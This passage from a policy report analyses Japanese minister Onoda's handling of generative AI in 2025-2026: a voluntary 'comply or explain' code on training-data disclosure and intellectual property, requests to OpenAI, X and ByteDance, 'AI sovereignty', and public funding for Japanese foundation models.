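During these disputes, the government was writing a code on generative AI and intellectual property. This work also started before Onoda took office. Intellectual property officials told the November panel that, while preparing the government's 2025 plan, they had raised the need for AI companies to disclose more and for creators to earn money from licences.

Onoda presented the next plan, the Intellectual Property Strategic Program 2026, on 12 June. According to Cabinet Secretariat minutes, protecting intellectual property in the age of generative AI was one of its five main themes. She justified the plan mostly in economic terms, saying that Japanese content now earned more than 6 trillion yen abroad and had become a core industry.

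The government adopted the code on 25 August, while she was still minister. Companies that accept all or part of it notify the government and describe their training methods and data on their websites, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026). At the final meeting on the draft, officials called the code soft law, meaning rules without legal force, according to 内閣府's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）* (2026). The headline of an earlier Jiji Press article, *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data* (2026), suggests the code is compulsory, but the article itself describes the government as "urging" disclosure.

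The code uses a "comply or explain" approach, in which a company either follows a principle or gives its reasons for not doing so. The December 2025 draft, in the Cabinet Office's *Principle-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*, contains three principles:

- AI companies publish an outline of their models, training data and web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically), and of what they do to prevent infringement.
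- A person who is taking or preparing legal action can ask whether a particular website was among the training data.
- A user who has generated an image or other work can ask the same question about a website that contains something similar.

The second principle could help the owner of a character like Ultraman find out what a developer had copied, which would otherwise be difficult. The draft also covers foreign companies that offer services in Japan, and a company cannot excuse itself just by saying it has no system for answering. But the Cabinet Office only publishes a list of the companies that have notified it, and does not check whether what they say is true.

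Masayuki Watanabe of the law firm Miyake told companies in *生成AI知財プリンシプル・コード セミナー資料* (2026) that they could not ignore the code, because customers and business partners could see from the list who had accepted it. That pressure should work on a Japanese software firm that sells to large companies, but it is less likely to work on a foreign video app whose users want free clips of Ultraman.

CODA had the same worry. In April it supported the draft and its coverage of foreign companies, but pointed out that foreign companies were behind the infringement cases that had come to light. It feared that companies following the code would bear the costs while rivals profited from ignoring it, and asked for a system to monitor compliance. The draft also drew 2,161 public comments. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, some people wanted binding rules, or legislation if a certain number of companies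 refused to follow the code, while others thought disclosure alone would deter abuse.

### Did requests without penalties work?

In November 2025 the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association told the government that it had repeatedly asked AI companies to get permission before using news articles, but had seen no improvement. It called new legislation urgent. The newspapers have a financial interest in being paid, but their experience is relevant because they had made the same kind of voluntary request as the government.

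The best argument for requests is speed. The Cabinet Office contacted OpenAI six days after Sora 2 came out, while a lawsuit against a foreign company could take years. For someone whose photograph is circulating on X, a working filter soon helps more than a fine much later. Officials can also ask for a filter without first proving that anyone broke the law, which is useful when the legality of training is so uncertain.

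In April, Atsushi Okada, a lawyer on the expert panel, proposed that the government quickly use the Act's investigation powers against malicious infringement, while making it easier for willing owners to license their work and get paid. He warned that treating creators and AI companies simply as opponents could hollow out both industries, according to the April minutes. His proposal is sensible, but the investigations depend on companies choosing to answer questions.

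Japan's influence was probably greatest over Sora 2, but the evidence is mixed. The complaints were largely about Japanese characters, and OpenAI agreed to delete videos and kept talking to CODA. However, Altman promised changes at about the same time as the Cabinet Office's request, and CODA was still objecting to an opt-out system three weeks later. With Grok, X was under pressure from many governments, some of which had real powers. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in the *Technology Secretary statement on xAI's Grok image generation and editing tool* that she expected the regulator Ofcom to use its full legal powers.

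The Seedance dispute is a harder case for critics of cooperation, because ByteDance and Hollywood studios settled it with a voluntary agreement. But the studios had backed their letters with a credible threat of lawsuits. Japanese copyright owners can also sue, though Onoda could not sue on their behalf.

The request to OpenAI also did not stop ByteDance from launching a product with the same problem four months later. Without any new law, Onoda could have made her own requests harder to ignore by setting a public deadline, as the MPA did, and publishing any answers she received. The reports of her two press conferences include no deadline for X or ByteDance.

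## How did she connect AI with economic security and foreign influence?

Onoda said AI decides a country's strength and that Japan had to invest in it, but she presented her economic security policy almost separately from AI. The cabinet joined the two subjects in July 2026 by making "AI sovereignty" part of the second AI Basic Plan. Her colleagues used stronger language than she did about dependence on foreign AI, and another ministry led the work on AI-generated falsehoods.

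### Her aims for economic security

In her first press conference statement, reprinted in her November 2025 newsletter, Onoda promised to secure Japan's autonomy and make the country indispensable to others. She also promised stronger supply chains, measures against leaks of key technology and closer work with allies. She did not mention AI in that passage, but in a later one she called it a technology that "determines national strength" (translated). The second plan shows more clearly how her aims apply to AI, but it is a cabinet text, though she oversaw it.

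Autonomy means Japan can keep essential services running without another country's consent. A ministry that relies on one foreign AI model may lose it if the supplier closes the service or the supplier's government bans exports. Indispensability is a defence against this, because other countries are less likely to cut Japan off if they need something from it. Japanese companies already make important chip materials and equipment, and ministers hoped data from Japanese workplaces would give the country another advantage.

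The supply chain for AI includes minerals, chips, data centres and electricity. Kunihiro Tanaka of Sakura Internet told the expert panel in April 2026 that computing power and electricity were scarce worldwide, and that new data centres were causing disputes with residents, according to the minutes.

Leaks are harder to stop in AI than in most industries, because a trained model is a file that someone can copy. In the Cabinet Office's English text of the plan, ministers warned that trade secrets could leak abroad as organisations share more data. They also wanted to offer better treatment and living conditions to attract top AI researchers from other countries. This can conflict with preventing leaks, since a laboratory that recruits worldwide has more people to check.

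Onoda promised to carry out such checks by steadily applying a law on economic security information that took effect in May 2025. Under the law, the government examines the backgrounds of officials and company staff before they may handle sensitive information that it has designated. The system would not normally cover a start-up's own model or training data, so the law would do little to stop an employee from taking them to a foreign rival.

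### What she told parliament and the panel

Onoda does not mention Chinese AI services in the newsletter or in the panel's April and June minutes. Her complaint about ByteDance, a Chinese company, concerned copyright. The omission is weak evidence that she had no view on these services, because these sources are a small sample of her statements. 日本時事新聞 counted 483 answers that she gave in parliament as a minister between 7 November 2025 and 30 October 2026. The answers covered all her subjects, and 83 were in the upper house's special committee on digital society and AI.

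Much of her work on economic security was on legislation. She attended a meeting of outside experts on the subject on 30 January 2026, according to 内閣官房's *「経済安全保障法制に関する有識者会議」（第15回）議事要旨* (2026). She also got a revision of the 2022 Economic Security Promotion Act through parliament. The Act matters for AI because it lets the government support supplies of critical goods, including semiconductors.

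She connected AI with security most directly on 26 June, when the panel discussed the draft of the second plan. According to the minutes, she said AI technology and the international situation around the most capable models were changing far faster than expected. She said how Japan uses AI directly affects its economic, defence and technological strength, so the government and companies had to invest together.

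Onoda then cited a projection of more than 370 trillion yen in public and private investment in strategic fields by fiscal 2040, including over 100 trillion yen for AI and semiconductors. She took the figure as a sign of high expectations for AI. But in the second plan's breakdown, about two thirds of the AI and semiconductor money is for semiconductors, so the total is better evidence of hopes for chip factories than of hopes for Japanese AI models.

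She also promised to take part in international discussions on governing the most capable AI, which she had not mentioned in April. She does not seem to have wanted to exclude American AI, since she had welcomed Anthropic's agreement with AISI in November, and her economic security statement called for closer cooperation with allies.

Since the September reshuffle, Furukawa has been responsible for AI strategy. Onoda still handles economic security and policy on foreign nationals, but no longer speaks as AI minister. She continued to answer questions in parliament until at least 30 October. On 20 November, 日本時事新聞 named her next big tasks as a bill on land near sensitive sites and a policy on admitting foreign nationals, neither of which is mainly about AI.

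### What "AI sovereignty" means

*世界が再注目、実現に動き出すソブリンAI* (Tanabe 2025, Daiwa Institute of Research) defines the older term, "sovereign AI", as the ability of a country or company to develop and run AI with its own data and technology, while depending on outsiders as little as possible.

The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) preferred the term "AI sovereignty", and a heading in its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) describes the move to it from the earlier term. The party wanted Japan to be technologically independent but stay connected to innovation abroad, as News On Japan's *AI Sovereignty Key to Japan's Future Strategy* reported. Two months later, the cabinet wrote of "open" AI sovereignty. That is a realistic aim for a country that cannot make everything itself, but it still requires a decision about which parts must be Japanese.

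The cabinet gave priority to government, defence and critical infrastructure. In those areas it wanted more control over computing power, data, models and applications, and it wanted work to continue if a supplier stopped providing its service. More generally, it wanted organisations to use several models instead of one. Ministers called Gennai, the AI service for civil servants, an example of this approach. In slides from May 2026, the Digital Agency promised that Gennai would use Japanese-built language models to secure the country's autonomy.

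In June, panel members had discussed the danger of losing access to AI models. Ren Ito of Sakana AI argued that if Japan could use many different models, nobody would gain much by cutting it off from one. He did not think Japan had to build everything, as long as it could make important decisions independently. Yosuke Okada of ABEJA thought full self-sufficiency was unrealistic and wanted a clear division between what Japan must secure at home and what it can leave to partners. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony said Japan should consider the security risk of an AI embargo.

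Such an embargo was a real possibility. Four days later, Anthropic said it could start offering its Claude Fable 5 model again because the US Commerce Department had lifted export controls on it, according to a short item published beside News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*.

Ito's approach works well if one company fails or raises its prices, but less well if all the best models are American and the US government restricts them together. In that case Japan needs a model it controls, even if that model is somewhat worse.

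In August, after the cabinet had adopted the plan, government experts warned that foreign providers could suspend their services or extract data, according to the OECD's AI-written summary *Japan Assesses Risks of Relying on Foreign AI for National Security* (2026). In October, after Onoda had left the AI post, outside experts asked the government to secure sovereignty at each of five layers of AI, as 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明* (2026) reported.

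### Public money for Japanese models

The government's AI budget rose from 196.9 billion yen in fiscal 2025 to 502.7 billion yen in fiscal 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. More than three quarters of the 2026 budget, 387.3 billion yen, was for one new project. The project aims to develop a foundation model, a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks. It is meant to handle several kinds of data and be usable in robots and other machines.

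Only 43.8 billion yen was for promoting the use of AI, even though Onoda advised that Japan should start by trying AI out. However, training a large model costs far more than teaching people to use one, and the total leaves out some spending on use that officials could not separate from other programmes.

The industry ministry runs the project. In December Takaichi had told Akazawa, the industry minister, to develop a trustworthy Japanese foundation model for physical AI, according to the Headquarters' minutes. On 30 June 2026 the ministry said it had chosen a group that includes Noetra, a new company whose core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. News On Japan reported that the group would receive about 390 billion yen in fiscal 2026 and up to about 1 trillion yen over five years. The 390 billion yen is probably the money in the budget.

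Sony and NEC also have staff on the expert panel. The panel did not choose who got the money, but both companies have an interest in the increased investment in Japanese AI that its members call for.

### Matsumoto's "AI colony"

On 5 June 2026 Hisashi Matsumoto, then digital minister, said Japan had to press ahead with AI development "or we'll end up becoming an 'AI colony'". He was defending a bill that would let developers train AI on data such as medical and criminal records without people's consent, according to AsiaOne's *Japan could end up an 'AI colony' if it falls behind* (2026). Some opposition parties worried about data leaks. The bill has since become law and penalises developers who break its conditions.

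In her June remarks to the panel, Onoda, like Matsumoto, treated falling behind as a danger to the country. She spoke of strength and investment, while he spoke of subjection to foreigners. Her "counter-offensive" was also combative, but it described a race Japan could still join. Matsumoto used his argument to justify a specific loss of individual control over data.

The "colony" argument supports that bill less strongly than it supports public investment. Easier access to medical records reduces Japan's dependence only if Japanese developers benefit more than foreign ones. It also gives more developers sensitive data, which makes leaks more likely unless they protect it well.

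### Could Japanese models end up expensive and second-rate?

At the June meeting, Yoshihiro Kawahara, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, said a single company may spend several trillion yen over ten years on a technology such as self-driving cars, so even Japan's large AI budget could do little more than seed development. Shoji Watanabe also acknowledges in his slides *AIの現状と課題* (2025), which include personal opinions, that Japan struggles to compete on the size of general models. If the new model trails foreign ones, companies may not use it, and officials who have to use it may do worse work.

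The government's answer, as in the first plan, is that Japan should compete where it has good data of its own. Watanabe's slides support this in part, suggesting that small models can also perform well and that whoever uses high-quality data well will have the advantage in specialised AI. Yoshimasa Hayashi, then internal affairs minister, added a cultural reason in December. He wanted Japan to get better at building AI with a strong knowledge of Japan, so that it would not depend too heavily on foreign generative AI.

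Japan also pays foreigners more for digital services than it earns from them, and this digital deficit was 6.7 trillion yen in 2024. 鶴岡 (2025) warned in *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*, a presentation for the industry ministry, that complete dependence on foreign AI could widen the deficit. Kitano expected the same, because AI services cost about ten times as much per unit as older cloud services.

The answer about data is convincing for robots, since Japan has many robot makers and factories. The answer about the deficit depends on people choosing Japanese models, and even then developers may have to buy foreign chips to train them. A better reason for the spending is to have a backup. A power company or ministry could keep working with a backup model that was good enough for the job, even if it wasn't the best in the world. Ito suggested that the government help judge what level of ability each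 field needs, which would give taxpayers a way to tell whether a Japanese model had succeeded. Onoda did not respond to Kawahara's doubts or Ito's suggestion in her closing remarks.

### Disinformation and foreign influence

Onoda said little on this subject in her recorded remarks to the panel. In June, Shinichi Yamaguchi asked the government to treat information manipulation by autonomous AI as a security risk as serious as AI cyberattacks. Yamaguchi warned that people tend to find ways around detection tools and watermarks, which then have to be updated repeatedly.

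The lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka suspected that AI bots had written many of the roughly 9,000 public comments on the draft plan, and he wanted the government to take countermeasures. Onoda thanked everyone who had commented and said the security risks of AI were becoming more serious, but she did not mention bots or information manipulation. She also did not mention elections or foreign influence operations in her newsletter or in her April and June remarks.

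Her colleagues were more involved in the issue than she was. Ishiba had named disinformation as a risk of AI in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became popular, according to Japan Today's *Japan to outline steps for AI development use amid DeepSeek rise*. In December Hayashi told the Headquarters that the internal affairs ministry would develop technology to counter AI-made falsehoods. That ministry, which also oversees election law, leads this work under the second plan, while the National Police Agency leads on fraud and other crimes that use AI. Yamaguchi had asked ministers to include information manipulation, but they chose cyberattacks as the plan's example of a national security risk from AI agents.
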